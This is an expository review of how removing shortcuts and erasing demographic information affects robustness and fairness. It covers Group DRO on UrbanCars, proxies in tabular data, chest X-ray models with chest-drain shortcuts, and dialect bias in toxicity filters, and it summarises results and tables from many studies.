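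| Training method | Misleading background | Misleading object | Both misleading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 82.3% | 86.4% | 28.4% |
| Group DRO with background labels | 91.8% | 69.1% | 39.5% |
| Group DRO with object labels | 64.3% | 95.2% | 40.8% |
| Group DRO with both sets of labels | 80.7% | 88.0% | 75.2% |

Group DRO with only background labels raised accuracy by 11 points on the hardest pictures but lowered it by 17 points on pictures where only the object was misleading. If the object were a protected attribute, the model would have become more robust but less fair. The published figures imply that, on pictures with a typical background, the equalized-odds gap between objects grew from about 13 points to 29, averaged over the two kinds of car.

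Alavi (2026), in *Peel, Don't Whack*, explains this pattern with a simple linear model. Every feature has a strength. A prediction is correct if the strength of the useful feature, plus that of the shortcuts that point to the right label, exceeds the strength of the shortcuts that point to the wrong one:

useful feature + helpful shortcuts − misleading shortcuts > 0

Suppose the useful feature has a strength of 3, the background 4 and the object 2. If only the background misleads, the total is 3 + 2 − 4 = 1, so the model is right. Removing the object leaves 3 − 4 = −1, so the model is wrong, because the object had offset part of the background's effect. Yet the worst case, in which both mislead, improves from −3 to −1. Removing only the background would make the model right for every group, since even when the object misleads, the total is 3 − 2 = 1.

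Alavi proved that in this model removing another shortcut never lowers worst-group accuracy, although it can lower accuracy for particular groups. Khani and Liang's hair-colour result does not contradict this, because they defined groups by earrings alone, whereas Alavi takes the worst case over every combination of shortcuts and assumes the shortcuts are independent among examples with the same label.

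Tests on real photographs matched the theory. Alavi added a watermark to the Waterbirds pictures as a second shortcut and removed each shortcut by randomizing it in the training images. Randomizing the background raised worst-group accuracy from 66.5% to 93.4%, but lowered accuracy on pictures where only the watermark was misleading from 97.3% to 93.5%. Randomizing both raised worst-group accuracy to 98.2%. In a harder test with eight artificial shortcuts on pictures of cats and dogs, removing four of them lowered accuracy by 42 points on pictures whose only misleading shortcuts were among the other four.

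Removing several shortcuts together avoids much of this, if developers know which shortcuts to remove. Li and colleagues trained a separate final layer for each kind of altered image and combined the layers according to which alteration a new picture resembled. When both cues in UrbanCars were misleading, accuracy was 5.9 points lower than on data like the training set, compared with 69.2 points lower after ordinary training. Dwivedi, Kumar and Kurmi also remove several shortcuts at once in *Multi-Attribute Bias Mitigation via Representation Learning* (2025). They report gains in worst-group accuracy of up to 8%, but their method needs labels for each shortcut during training. Neither approach covers a shortcut that nobody has identified. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) points out that tests for known shortcuts cannot establish that a model has switched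 to meaningful features.

### What deletion does guarantee

If a model has no access to a feature, changing that feature doesn't change the model's prediction as long as the other inputs stay the same. For example, masking identity terms makes "I'm gay" and "I'm straight" identical inputs to a toxicity filter, so they get the same score. This satisfies counterfactual token fairness, a criterion for individual cases that requires no causal graph.

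Khani and Liang measured a form of robustness that worst-group accuracy does not capture. They counted a lipstick prediction as robust only if it was correct both with the earrings input switched on and with it off. By that standard, deleting the input raised accuracy from 66.7% to 82.5%. They proved that in their linear setting, deletion always improves this kind of robustness.

Deleting the shortcut feature does not necessarily change group error rates. In the linear theory, the self-trained model never uses the shortcut, yet every group has exactly the same error as before the deletion. Counterfactual fairness can also fail, because the deleted attribute may have influenced inputs that the model still uses.

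### Proxies that survive deletion

Leaving a protected attribute out of a model is an old idea called fairness through unawareness. *AI Fairness Beyond Complete Demographics* (2025) describes it as generally insufficient because proxies such as a person's location can carry the same information. *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* measured how well the other features in standard datasets predict the attribute. The AUROC was 0.93 for gender in the Adult income data and 0.98 for ethnicity in a dataset on crime rates, but only 0.69 for race in COMPAS.

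These proxies can defeat the purpose of deleting the feature. The same study changed 20% of the high-income labels among women in the training data to low-income, then trained income classifiers without access to gender. The gap in true-positive rates between men and women grew from 8 points to 21, and to 55 when all of those labels were changed. Removing the strongest proxies one at a time weakened the effect. On COMPAS, where the proxies for race were weaker, false labels made no statistically significant difference.

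Removing proxies also removes whatever else they predict. Sharma (2026), in *Now You See Me Now You Don't*, proposes a compromise for lenders, who routinely discard such features. Sharma's test looks for any range of a feature's values in which members of a protected group are unusually common, because an average correlation can miss a small but revealing range. It flags the feature if their share in that range reaches

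T = Bπ / (1 − π + Bπ)

where π is the group's share of the population and B is the strength of evidence that the lender chooses. With B = 19, the threshold is 95% for a group that makes up half the population but 37% for one that makes up 3%. A uniform threshold of 95% would rarely flag proxies for small groups.

Sharma then adjusts the flagged feature instead of deleting it. For example, a long credit history can reveal that an applicant is old. Capping its length hides some of that information but keeps some of its value for predicting repayment. Sharma's general method learns a correction for each person from the other features. In tests on synthetic and public data, the adjusted features revealed less about group membership and gave better predictions than deletion did. The test examines one feature at a time, however, so features that each pass may still reveal a person's group when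 combined.

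## Erasing demographic information from medical image models

Neural networks can predict a patient's race from a chest X-ray with high accuracy, even though doctors cannot. Developers cannot delete this information from an image as they would delete a column for sex or race from a table, so they have to change the network's internal representation of the image. They hope that a model cannot use race as a shortcut if its representation contains no information about race. But a representation can also contain information that the model never uses, and erasing that information may achieve nothing.

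### Measuring encoding with a probe

Encoding is the degree to which an attribute can be predicted from a model's internal representation. To measure it, researchers train a network to diagnose a disease, freeze all its layers except the last, and train a small new classifier, called a probe, to predict the attribute from the frozen features. Brown, Tomasev and colleagues (2022) did this for age in *Detecting Shortcut Learning for Fair Medical AI using Shortcut Testing*, using three networks that diagnosed chest conditions. The probes were wrong by 11.3 to 11.9 years on average. Guessing the average age for everyone gave an error of 13.6 years, and a network trained specifically to predict age had an error of 6.4 years. So the diagnostic networks encoded age, but much less than they could have.

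A probe can succeed even if the features contain nothing except the correct diagnosis. Petersen, Ferrante and colleagues (2023), in *Are demographically invariant models and representations in medical imaging fair?*, give the example of breast cancer, which is so much more common in women that any accurate diagnosis is a clue to the patient's sex. The size of this effect is easy to calculate. If a model is always right and its diagnosis is its only feature, a probe for group membership has an AUROC of

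1/2 + D/2

where D is the difference between the groups' base rates. With base rates of 60% and 20%, that is 0.70, although the model knows nothing about the patient beyond the disease. Petersen and colleagues show that groups become easier to identify when a model diagnoses several diseases, because each difference in prevalence adds a clue.

### Testing whether the model uses what it encodes

Brown and colleagues developed shortcut testing to find out whether encoding affects fairness. They give the network a second output, which predicts age from the same features used for the diagnosis. During training, they multiply this output's influence on the shared features by a chosen factor. A positive factor makes the features encode age more strongly, and a negative one less strongly. They then use a newly trained probe to measure how strongly each network encodes age, and check whether fairness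 changes with it.

Their main test used chest X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), labelled for effusion, which is fluid around the lungs. Besides the original data, they used a biased version, which left out many older patients without effusion and many younger patients with it, and a balanced version, in which patients with and without effusion had similar ages. For each dataset they trained 125 networks, five for each of 25 factors. The AUROC in the table is for networks without the age output.

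| Training data | Age difference between patients with and without effusion | Correlation between the probe's age error and unfairness | AUROC for effusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 3.1 years | −0.22 | 0.882 |
| Biased | 11.2 years | −0.67 | 0.901 |
| Balanced | About zero | 0.12 (not significant) | 0.883 |

A larger age error means weaker encoding, so a negative correlation means that networks encoding age more strongly were less fair. To measure unfairness, Brown and colleagues fitted one curve for how the true-positive rate changes with age and another for the false-positive rate. They averaged the absolute slopes of the two curves, s, and converted the result into a disparity per decade:

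disparity = e^(10s) − 1

The curves are logistic, so strictly these percentages describe changes in odds.

They then compared networks that encoded age about equally, with probe errors between 8.5 and 9.5 years. The average disparity was 1.6% per decade for networks trained on balanced data and 47% for those trained on biased data. Age barely predicted effusion in the balanced data, so training did not push the networks to use age, even though they encoded it.

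In a second test, which involved detecting enlarged hearts on X-rays, networks that encoded race more strongly had larger equalized-odds gaps (correlation 0.47). Some networks were fairer than the original and just as accurate. On the biased effusion data, encoding age more weakly roughly halved the disparity but slightly reduced accuracy.

In a model for skin conditions, by contrast, changing how strongly the model encoded age had no significant effect on fairness. Patients with acne were on average 18.6 years younger than the other patients, the model encoded age strongly, and its performance on acne varied with age by up to 53% per decade. Brown and colleagues conclude that this variation has a different main cause. For example, acne may look different in older patients, or its labels may be less reliable. However, the correlation between age encoding and fairness was −0.18, almost as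 large as the −0.22 they took as a sign of shortcut learning in the original X-ray data. They acknowledge that their test detects whether a shortcut affects fairness but doesn't measure the size of the effect.

### Closing the gaps at the home hospital

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) studied the same question on a larger scale in *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization*. They trained 3,456 networks on MIMIC-CXR, a collection of 357,167 chest X-rays from Boston. Each network performed one of four tasks: detecting effusion, detecting a collapsed lung, detecting an enlarged heart, or deciding that an X-ray shows no abnormality. For each task, they considered four attributes (age, race, sex, and sex combined with race) and six training algorithms, each with 12 settings and three random starting points.

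The algorithms were ordinary training, group DRO, resampling, a method that averages a network's parameters over the course of training, and two forms of adversarial training. In adversarial training, a second network learns to predict the attribute from the features, while the feature layers learn to prevent this. One form does this for all patients together. The other aims to make the features of women and men with the same diagnosis indistinguishable.

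Yang and colleagues measured fairness by comparing underdiagnosis, or how often a model misses disease, across groups. Under ordinary training, the gaps between patients aged 18 to 40 and those over 80 reached 30 percentage points. Stronger encoding of demographic information was associated with larger gaps. The correlation was 0.82 for age in recognizing a normal X-ray, 0.71 for race in detecting effusion, and 0.59 for sex in detecting a collapsed lung.

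The gaps could be closed at the hospital that supplied the training data. In detecting enlarged hearts, ordinary training left a 20-point gap in missed cases between the youngest and oldest adults. Group DRO and adversarial training produced models with almost no gap and a similar AUROC. Yang and colleagues found similar results when they judged performance by the AUROC of the worst-served group, so a model could do well on both robustness and fairness at that hospital.

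These models were less well calibrated by group. Among those that recognized normal X-rays, models with smaller underdiagnosis gaps tended to have larger differences in calibration error, with correlations from −0.45 for sex and race combined to −0.85 for age. Kleinberg and colleagues proved that this conflict arises when groups have unequal base rates. Calibration matters because a hospital that treats everyone above a fixed predicted risk will overtreat a group whose risk the model overestimates. Fairer models also had lower F1 scores for recognizing normal X-rays.

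### Fairness at another hospital

Yang and colleagues next tested the networks on X-rays from five other collections, from California, Maryland, Spain and Vietnam. The networks with the highest AUROC in Boston also tended to have the highest AUROC elsewhere, but fairness often didn't carry over. Across the 16 combinations of task and attribute, the correlation between a network's gap in Boston and its gap elsewhere ranged from 0.98 for effusion and age to −0.50 for a collapsed lung and sex combined with race. It was negative in five combinations, meaning that networks that were fairer in Boston tended to be less fair elsewhere, and below 0.5 in another three.

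One reason for the contrast is that AUROC measures only how well a model ranks patients. Missed diagnoses also depend on the cut-off, and a cut-off that gives women and men equal error rates in one hospital may not do so in another. The earlier proof that equalized odds still holds when base rates change does not apply here, because it assumes that X-rays within each group look the same everywhere. Yang and colleagues found that the collections differed in the images themselves as well as in how common each disease was.

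To trace where a gap comes from, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *The Limits of Fair Medical Imaging AI In The Wild*, an earlier version of the study, split it into parts:

gap at the new hospital = gap at home + change for one group − change for the other

They applied this formula to an ordinary model that was trained to recognize normal X-rays on CheXpert, the California collection, and tested on the Boston data. A false positive here is a sick patient whom the model classifies as healthy. In California, the false-positive rates for women and men differed by only 0.1 points. In Boston, the rate rose by 3.9 points for women and 0.8 for men, leaving a gap of 3.2 points (the published figures are rounded and add up to 3.0). Almost the whole gap therefore came from the move to the Boston data. The formula does not explain why the move affected women more. Differences in the patients,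 the equipment or the labelling could have been responsible.

Yang and colleagues compared eight rules for choosing a model when a developer has data from only one hospital, considering only networks whose accuracy was close to the best. They tested each rule in 42 combinations of outside dataset, task and attribute, and compared the chosen network with the one that was fairest on the outside data. Choosing the network that encoded the attribute most weakly gave smaller fairness gaps on average than choosing the one with the smallest gap on the original hospital's data. Of the six algorithms, adversarial training on all patients together had the smallest average gaps.

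The evidence for this rule is weaker than the published p-values suggest. Some are below 10⁻⁹⁰, which could not come from comparing 42 results with 42 others. They seem to come from comparing a thousand random resamples of the same results, and taking more resamples would make them even smaller. The 42 combinations also share datasets and networks, so they are not independent tests.

### What strict invariance requires

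Petersen and colleagues argue against aiming for representations that encode no demographic information. A representation is invariant if it has the same distribution in every group, so that no probe can predict group membership from it better than chance. Predictions made from an invariant representation satisfy demographic parity, so if two groups have different base rates, their error rates must add up to at least the difference.

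A weaker form of invariance requires equal distributions only among patients with the same diagnosis. It implies equalized odds and allows base rates to differ, but it can also hide real differences in severity. Suppose 80% of sick men have severe disease and the rest have mild disease, while sick women are split evenly. If the representation reflects severity, its distribution can be the same for both sexes only if the model treats some severe cases in men as mild or some mild cases in women as severe. Two patients with the same signs of disease may then get different predictions because of their sex, which invariance is supposed to prevent. Equal error rates at a particular cut-off don't require this invariance.

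Invariance also depends on the dataset, so a network that is invariant on carefully selected training data may not be invariant on the patients a hospital sees. Petersen and colleagues suggest that some encoding of demographic information could be useful, because a network might learn the physical differences that matter for a diagnosis instead of relying on broad categories such as race. That could help patients who fall between categories, though the researchers call this view highly idealized.

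Their argument relies mainly on known theorems and concerns strict invariance. They accept that a weaker penalty might help if it removed only unnecessary encoding, and they recommend Brown and colleagues' method to developers who want to prevent shortcut learning.

### Linear erasure in foundation models

Many hospitals will not train a diagnostic network from scratch. They can take a foundation model, a large network already trained on many images, and train only a small classifier on its frozen features. *Demographic Encoding Is Not Exposure* (Askari and Golnari, November 2026) tested erasure in this setting, using CheXpert X-rays from 15,000 patients and two foundation models, BiomedCLIP and RAD-DINO.

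The method, least-squares concept erasure (LEACE), makes the smallest linear change to the foundation model's features that gives every group the same average, without retraining the model. On the data used to calculate that change, no linear classifier can predict the demographic attribute from the changed features better than chance. A nonlinear classifier may still succeed, because groups with the same average can differ in other ways.

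Askari and Golnari erased age, race and sex together and trained small neural networks on the result. Each gap in the table is the rate at which the model called sick patients healthy in the given age group, minus the same rate among patients aged 60 to 80, averaged over three runs. The other rows give the AUROC of the probes.

| | BiomedCLIP, before | BiomedCLIP, after | RAD-DINO, before | RAD-DINO, after |
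|---|---|---|---|---|
| Underdiagnosis gap, under 40 | 16.7 points | 5.4 points | 13.6 points | 10.1 points |
| Underdiagnosis gap, 40 to 60 | 8.6 points | 3.5 points | 6.9 points | 5.1 points |
| Age, linear probe | 0.746 | 0.442 | 0.872 | 0.511 |
| Age, nonlinear probe | 0.820 | 0.561 | 0.853 | 0.692 |
| Sex, nonlinear probe | 0.914 | 0.794 | 0.998 | 0.994 |

Erasure narrowed the age gaps for both models. The gaps narrowed more for BiomedCLIP, which retained less information about age, but two models are too few to establish a pattern. For RAD-DINO, a nonlinear probe could still identify a patient's sex almost perfectly after erasure, yet the underdiagnosis gap between women and men was close to zero both before and after. This is further evidence that a model can strongly encode an attribute without its error rates differing between groups.

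The results for other groups were less clear. Before erasure, BiomedCLIP missed disease less often in patients over 80 than in those aged 60 to 80, by 2.7 points. After erasure, it missed disease more often in the older group, by 3.5 points. The gap in missed disease between Black and white patients fell from 9.5 points to 4.4 for BiomedCLIP, but the change was not statistically significant, and the gap barely changed for RAD-DINO.

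Diagnostic AUROC fell by about 0.02 for BiomedCLIP and 0.01 for RAD-DINO. The gaps could have narrowed because the models found more disease in young patients or because they found less in older ones, so some of the improvement could be levelling down. Askari and Golnari also calculated the erasure from all the patients, including those in the test set, because they meant it as an experiment, not a method for hospitals to use. They did not test whether the smaller gaps would persist at another hospital. Their main question was about privacy, and an attacker could tell which patients had been in the training data about as well after erasure as before.

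### How much to erase

Yang and colleagues found that encoding was associated with unfairness, while Brown and colleagues found almost no unfairness in some networks that encoded age strongly. These results are compatible because encoding makes an attribute available to the model, while a link between attribute and label in the training data makes it useful for prediction. Yang and colleagues trained all their networks on the same Boston data, where that link was fixed, so differences in encoding could affect how much each network relied on the attribute. Brown and colleagues also changed the link. A probe can therefore help compare versions of a model trained on the same data, but its result for a single model does not show that the model is unfair.

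Petersen and colleagues' objection applies to complete erasure, and the methods that narrowed gaps probably stopped well short of it. Their later paper, *Is invariance all you need for algorithmic fairness?*, tested several strengths of erasure on CheXpert, with the task of detecting edema (fluid in the lungs). The researchers removed half the X-rays of women with edema, so 20.5% of women's X-rays and 30.9% of men's in the test data were positive. The calibration gap here is the difference between the sexes in how far the average predicted risk was from the actual rate.

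| Erasure of sex | AUROC of the probe for sex | Equalized-odds gap | Calibration gap | AUROC for edema |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.978 | 10.2 points | 1.3 points | 0.839 |
| Weak | 0.693 | 8.8 points | 1.8 points | 0.835 |
| Moderate | 0.631 | 1.9 points | 6.2 points | 0.835 |
| Strong | 0.623 | 4.8 points | 10.1 points | 0.830 |
| Strong, within each diagnosis | 0.596 | 1.6 points | 7.2 points | 0.834 |

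Moderate erasure removed most of the equalized-odds gap, but strong erasure widened it again. For enlarged hearts, the gap likewise fell from 9.2 points to 1.0 with moderate erasure and rose to 5.1 with strong erasure. Strong erasure probably made the model use sex in reverse, as the demographic-parity penalty did in the pneumonia experiment. Matching women and men within each diagnosis avoids this.

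Between moderate and strong erasure, the equalized-odds gap more than doubled while the probe's AUROC barely changed, so a developer relying on the probe would not have noticed. Calibration by group got worse at every step, as it did in Yang and colleagues' study, so even the setting with the best equalized odds had worse calibration than the model without erasure.

The base rates in the table also help explain why moderate erasure reduced accuracy so little. At these rates, a probe given only a perfect diagnosis would reach an AUROC of about 0.55, but a probe given the ordinary network's features reached 0.978, so most of the demographic information in those features was probably unnecessary for the task. *Rethinking Fair Representation Learning for Performance-Sensitive Tasks* points out that the theoretical case against erasure, when test data resemble the training data, assumes that ordinary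 training already ignores irrelevant information, which this network's training evidently had not done.

Erasure harms equalized odds and predictive performance more when groups' base rates are further apart. In Dutch census data where 20% of women and 62% of men had high-level occupations, strong erasure of sex reduced the demographic-parity gap from 30 points to 1. But it raised the equalized-odds gap from 5 points to 31 and lowered the AUROC from 0.90 to 0.71.

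None of these experiments explains why weak encoding of demographic information predicted fairness at other hospitals better than a small fairness gap where the model was trained. One possible explanation is that a small gap can result from two errors that cancel. Suppose a disease is harder to see in women, which alone would make a model miss 10% more of the cases in women than in men. If the model also treats being a woman as a sign of the disease, this shortcut could offset the difference and leave no gap. At a hospital with better images of women, only the shortcut's effect would remain, and the model would miss more disease in men. A model that hardly encodes sex cannot offset errors in this way, although it may still use other shortcuts, such as chest drains.

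A hospital with labelled X-rays of its own patients can measure error rates and calibration in each group and use the results to choose the strength of erasure, rather than relying on how much demographic information the model encodes. Yang and colleagues recommend continuing these checks after a model is in use. They point out that the US Food and Drug Administration does not require developers to validate clinical AI on data from outside hospitals, so a gap between groups that appears only when a model moves to a new hospital may go unnoticed until a hospital checks for it.

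## Shortcuts that are not the protected attribute but go with it

A model's error rates can differ between women and men even if the model never uses sex, because it may rely on another shortcut that is more common in one sex. Chest drains are a well-studied example. Doctors often treat a collapsed lung (pneumothorax) by inserting a tube to drain the trapped air, and the tube is visible on later X-rays. A model that relies on the tube will do well on treated patients and worse on untreated patients, who most need a diagnosis.

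### How a shortcut creates a gap between groups

Suppose 100 women and 100 men have a collapsed lung. One model detects the condition in 90% of patients with a chest drain and 50% of patients without one, regardless of sex. A second model ignores drains and detects 70% of all cases.

| Sick patients | Number | Detected using drains | Detected ignoring drains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women with a drain | 40 | 36 | 28 |
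| Women without a drain | 60 | 30 | 42 |
| Men with a drain | 60 | 54 | 42 |
| Men without a drain | 40 | 20 | 28 |
| All women | 100 | 66 | 70 |
| All men | 100 | 74 | 70 |

The first model misses more women only because fewer of them have drains. Let d be the share of a group's sick patients who have a drain, and let t₁ and t₀ be the detection rates with and without one. The group's true-positive rate is t₀ + d·(t₁ − t₀), so the gap between men and women is

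(d_men − d_women) · (t₁ − t₀) = 0.2 × 0.4 = 8 points

False-positive rates follow the same formula, with d as the share of healthy patients who have a drain. Choosing test patients so that drains are equally common in both sexes makes the first factor zero without helping patients, whereas removing the shortcut from the model makes the second factor zero and does help them.

Removing the shortcut here improves both robustness and fairness. Detection among untreated patients rises from 50% to 70%, and the gap between the sexes closes. The model finds eight more untreated men and misses twelve more who already have a drain, so total detections among men fall by four, which looks like levelling down if treated and untreated men are counted together.

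The result is different if the gap has a second cause. Suppose collapsed lungs are also harder to see in women, which lowers both models' detection rates for women by 10 percentage points.

| Harder to see in women? | Drains more common in | Gap using drains | Gap ignoring drains |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | Men | 8 points | 0 points |
| Yes | Men | 18 points | 10 points |
| Yes | Women | 2 points | 10 points |

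In the last row, removing the shortcut raises detection in the worst-served group, untreated women, from 40% to 60%. But it widens the gap between the sexes from 2 points to 10, because the drains had offset most of the other problem.

Less data or worse labels for one group can have the same effect as harder cases. Larrazabal, Nieto and colleagues (2020) trained networks on X-rays of only one sex, and the networks consistently did worse on the other (*Gender imbalance in medical imaging datasets produces biased classifiers for computer-aided diagnosis*).

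The pacemaker experiment by Alloula and colleagues offers a check on the formula. Their ordinary network was 89.8% accurate on data with the same bias as the training set, and 65.9% accurate on test data in which pacemakers had no link to the disease. These figures imply an accuracy of about 98% when the pacemaker pointed to the right label and 34% when it pointed to the wrong one. Since the pacemaker matched the label for 95% of one sex and 80% of the other, the formula predicts an accuracy gap of 0.15 × 0.64, or 9.6 points. The measured gap was 11.6 points, and it fell to 5.2 points when the same network was tested on the data without the link.

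### Do drains explain the gap between women and men?

Chest X-ray models performed differently for women and men even when trained on equal numbers of each. Weng, Bigdeli and colleagues (2023), in *Are Sex-based Physiological Differences the Cause of Gender Bias*, investigated whether anatomy was responsible. They found that the relative performance for women and men differed strongly between two widely used datasets, NIH and CheXpert, and concluded that the main cause was something specific to each dataset.

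Olesen, Weng and colleagues (2024), in *Slicing Through Bias*, looked for that cause. They clustered X-rays that a network represented similarly, then compared the clusters with the best and worst predictions. The clusters differed in how many patients had drains. The network was also more confident of a collapsed lung when a drain was present, for both sexes and for both sick and healthy patients. Drains were not equally common in women and men:

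| Collection | Patients | Men with a drain | Women with a drain |
|---|---|---|---|
| NIH | Collapsed lung | 49.5% | 42.8% |
| CheXpert | Collapsed lung | 50.5% | 50.2% |
| CheXpert | No collapsed lung | 23.0% | 14.7% |

According to the formula, drains should help a model find more of the sick men in the NIH data but cause more false alarms among men in CheXpert. The same shortcut could therefore favour men in one dataset and women in the other, which would fit what Weng and colleagues saw.

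Olesen and colleagues then measured AUROC for each sex on CheXpert, using ten networks trained on different samples. At the dataset's original drain rates, AUROC differed significantly between women and men (p < 0.001). The difference was no longer significant (p > 0.1) when they selected test patients so that drains were equally common in both sexes. They concluded that drains cause a large part of the gap.

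This is good evidence but not proof. A non-significant difference may still be real, and only 972 CheXpert images had drain labels, many of them from non-experts. Patients' other illnesses also differed between clusters. Olesen and colleagues rebalanced the test patients without changing the network, so they did not show that a network trained to ignore drains would treat women and men equally.

Olesen and colleagues found a second possible shortcut in the cables of heart monitors. For atelectasis, in which part of a lung deflates, they labelled 100 images from each of the best and worst clusters. Among patients without the condition, cables appeared in 95% of the images in the worst cluster and 10% in the best. Among patients with it, cables appeared in 50% of the images in the worst cluster and 99% in the best. This pattern suggests that the network used cables as a sign of the disease.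 They did not test whether balancing the cables would close the gap between the sexes.

An earlier experiment suggests that drains are not the only cause of the difference between the sexes. In *Detecting Shortcuts in Medical Images*, Jiménez-Sánchez, Juodelyte and colleagues (2022) trained models on CheXpert and tested them on sets in which either all or none of the sick patients had drains. The AUROC was 0.85 with drains and 0.77 without. It was generally higher for women, even though sick men and women had the same drain rate in each set. Each set had only 600 images, so the sex difference may be partly due to chance.

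Later studies differ on whether chest X-ray models perform better for one sex. *Limitations of Public Chest Radiography Datasets for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) reports better performance for men in all its datasets. Lotfinia, Truhn and colleagues (2026), in *Race and gender differences in medical imaging models*, tested 117 chest X-ray models built on nine public image encoders and found no significant sex difference in AUROC in either CheXpert or NIH, though their test could have missed differences smaller than about 0.035. But with the same cut-off for all patients, false-positive rates differed significantly between the sexes in 55 of the 117 models on CheXpert and in none of the 54 tested on NIH.

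More drains among healthy men could produce such a difference on CheXpert, though Lotfinia and colleagues did not examine drains. They suggest checking the cut-off for each group before retraining a model. If drains are responsible, a higher cut-off for men could equalize false-positive rates and so improve fairness by that measure, but the model would be less robust because it would miss more men with untreated collapsed lungs.

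Models also seem to vary in how much they rely on drains. Sourget and colleagues (2025), in *Fairness and Robustness of CLIP-Based Models for Chest X-rays*, found that every image-text model they tested did better on patients with drains. Pedersen, Sydendal and colleagues (2026), in *Look What the Probes Dragged In!*, trained simple classifiers on the frozen features of one such model, MedCLIP. On the NIH data, the AUROC was 0.840 with drains and 0.812 without, and there was no notable difference between women and men, as expected if drains have only a small effect. But the drain labels for patients without a collapsed lung came from another classifier, which labelled 46% of them as having drains. Pedersen and colleagues checked five images that it had labelled as having no drain and found drains in three.

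### What the CivilComments groups measure

Toxicity filters rely on at least two shortcuts: words that name an identity, such as "gay", and features of African American English. Neither is the protected attribute if the concern is how a filter treats Black commenters.

CivilComments is a standard benchmark for the first shortcut. The version in *WILDS* (2020), a collection of tests for models used under changed conditions, has 450,000 online comments. Crowdworkers recorded whether each comment was toxic and which demographic identities it mentioned. Combining eight identities with the two toxicity labels gives 16 groups, such as non-toxic comments that mention Muslims. A filter's score is its worst-group accuracy.

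*Fisher-Glass Learning* (2026) tested one model whose worst group was harmless comments that mention Black people. The model classified 44.0% of these comments correctly and flagged the other 56%. Higher accuracy on this group would make it easier for anyone, Black or not, to discuss Black people online.

Raising worst-group accuracy would not necessarily help Black writers, because the groups depend on what a comment mentions, not on who wrote it. If a Black user complains about a late bus in African American English, the comment probably mentions none of the eight identities and belongs to none of the 16 groups. A filter could flag many comments like this and still have a high worst-group accuracy.

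### Why removing word shortcuts left dialect bias in place

In *Challenges in Automated Debiasing for Toxic Language Detection*, Zhou, Sap and colleagues (2021) tested both shortcuts on the same tweets. They trained a language model on about 86,000 tweets, 32,000 of them labelled toxic, and estimated each tweet's dialect from its words. They then tried methods that had reduced reliance on shortcuts in other language tasks.

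One method trains the main model together with a second model whose only input is the suspected shortcut, here the estimated dialect. The second model accounts for what dialect alone can predict, so the main model should learn from the rest. Zhou and colleagues discard the second model after training. Another method keeps only a third of the training data, such as the tweets that were hardest for an initial model, on the theory that easy examples contain the most shortcuts.

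They also ran the models on 12,000 tweets whose authors had reported their own race. The table shows the share of harmless tweets that each model flagged, followed by the shares of all tweets by white authors and by Black authors that it flagged.

| Training | Harmless, with identity words | Harmless, African American English | White authors | Black authors | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
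| Ordinary | 10.2% | 16.8% | 7.2% | 12.6% | 5.4 points |
| With a dialect-only model | Not reported | 16.1% | 7.5% | 12.6% | 5.1 points |
| Random third of the data | 9.3% | 16.7% | 8.3% | 13.2% | 5.0 points |
| Hardest third | 6.3% | 13.7% | 6.4% | 11.7% | 5.3 points |
| Easiest third | 5.9% | 19.5% | 8.5% | 16.3% | 7.8 points |
| Corrected labels | Not reported | 12.7% | 6.9% | 10.6% | 3.7 points |

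Training on the easiest third of the data gave the fewest false alarms on identity words but the largest difference between Black and white authors, so anyone who measured only those false alarms would have chosen the model with the largest difference. Training on the hardest third reduced false alarms for both identity words and dialect but barely changed the difference between authors. The method designed to remove dialect bias reduced that difference no more than training on a random third did.

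Identity words were also too rare to matter much for authors. They appeared in 602 of the 12,893 test tweets, so reducing the false alarm rate on those tweets from 10.2% to 5.9% would prevent false alarms on at most 0.2% of all tweets.

The tweets used to compare Black and white authors had no toxicity labels, so Zhou and colleagues assumed that both groups write toxic tweets equally often. If the sample reflects the mix of authors, it contains only about 1,100 tweets by Black authors, too few to distinguish most of the methods.

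The labels are a likely reason for the poor results. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (Sabadin, Harding and Kingston, 2026) describes a 2019 study which found that annotators were less likely to call a tweet offensive when they knew it was probably in African American English. Annotators without that knowledge probably marked some harmless tweets as toxic, and a model trained on their labels would learn to do the same.

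Zhou and colleagues therefore tried to correct the labels. They used GPT-3 to rewrite tweets from African American English into white-aligned English. If a classifier labelled the rewritten version harmless, they changed the original tweet's label to harmless. This changed 954 of the 8,260 toxic-labelled tweets in African American English. In a sample of 50, the researchers agreed with 84% of the changes on average. The model trained on the new labels had the smallest racial gap in flagging, though it was still about 1.5 times as likely to flag Black authors' tweets. Its F1 score fell from 92.3 to 91.6, but the test labels probably contained the same bias that the corrections had removed from the training labels. Zhou and colleagues warned against using the method in practice, partly because GPT-3's training data probably included little African American English.

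Scarce data may still be a problem. *Dialect vs Demographics* (2026) cites research showing that the quality and toxicity filters applied to language models' training data remove a disproportionate amount of African American English, which makes up 0.007% to 0.18% of documents in major datasets.

Tests since 2021 have found both shortcuts in newer systems. Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues (2025), in *Lost in Moderation*, sent five million queries to five commercial moderation services. The services often relied on words such as "black" to predict hate speech. They flagged too many comments that opposed hate or used slurs that the targeted community has reclaimed, and they missed hate expressed in coded language. Ghimire (2025), in *How AI Fails*, found that a widely used open model rated African American English 1.8 times as toxic, on average, as standard American English.

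Chance and Chang (2026), in *Policy Over Purpose*, compared nine systems (four general language models, four built for moderation and an older toxicity classifier) with community members' judgements of 300 posts containing one of three slurs. None reliably agreed with the community, and all did worst on language reclaimed by Black communities. Adding definitions of reclaimed and derogatory use to the prompt changed the models' explanations more than their decisions. The general models included GPT-4o and Llama 3, which are well behind current models, so newer ones may do better.

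### Applying a fairness criterion to drains

If a shortcut divides patients into groups, developers can apply a fairness criterion to those groups. *Prevalence calibration as shortcut mitigation* (Kina and Petersen, 2026) does this for patients with and without chest drains.

Ordinary training tends to produce scores that are calibrated by group. If 75% of the patients with drains in the training data have a collapsed lung, and 25% of those without, a calibrated model gives these two scores to patients whose X-rays are otherwise uninformative. Kina and Petersen propose calibrating both groups to the same prevalence π* instead. For a group with prevalence π_g in the training data, the conversion is

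new odds = old odds · [π* / (1 − π*)] / [π_g / (1 − π_g)]

Setting π* = 50% changes the odds from 3:1 to 1:1 for the patient with a drain and from 1:3 to 1:1 for the patient without, so both now have a score of 50%. In an anti-causal task, this cancels the term λ that an ideally trained ordinary model adds for the shortcut. Equal base rates also remove the conflict between calibration and equal average scores within each label.

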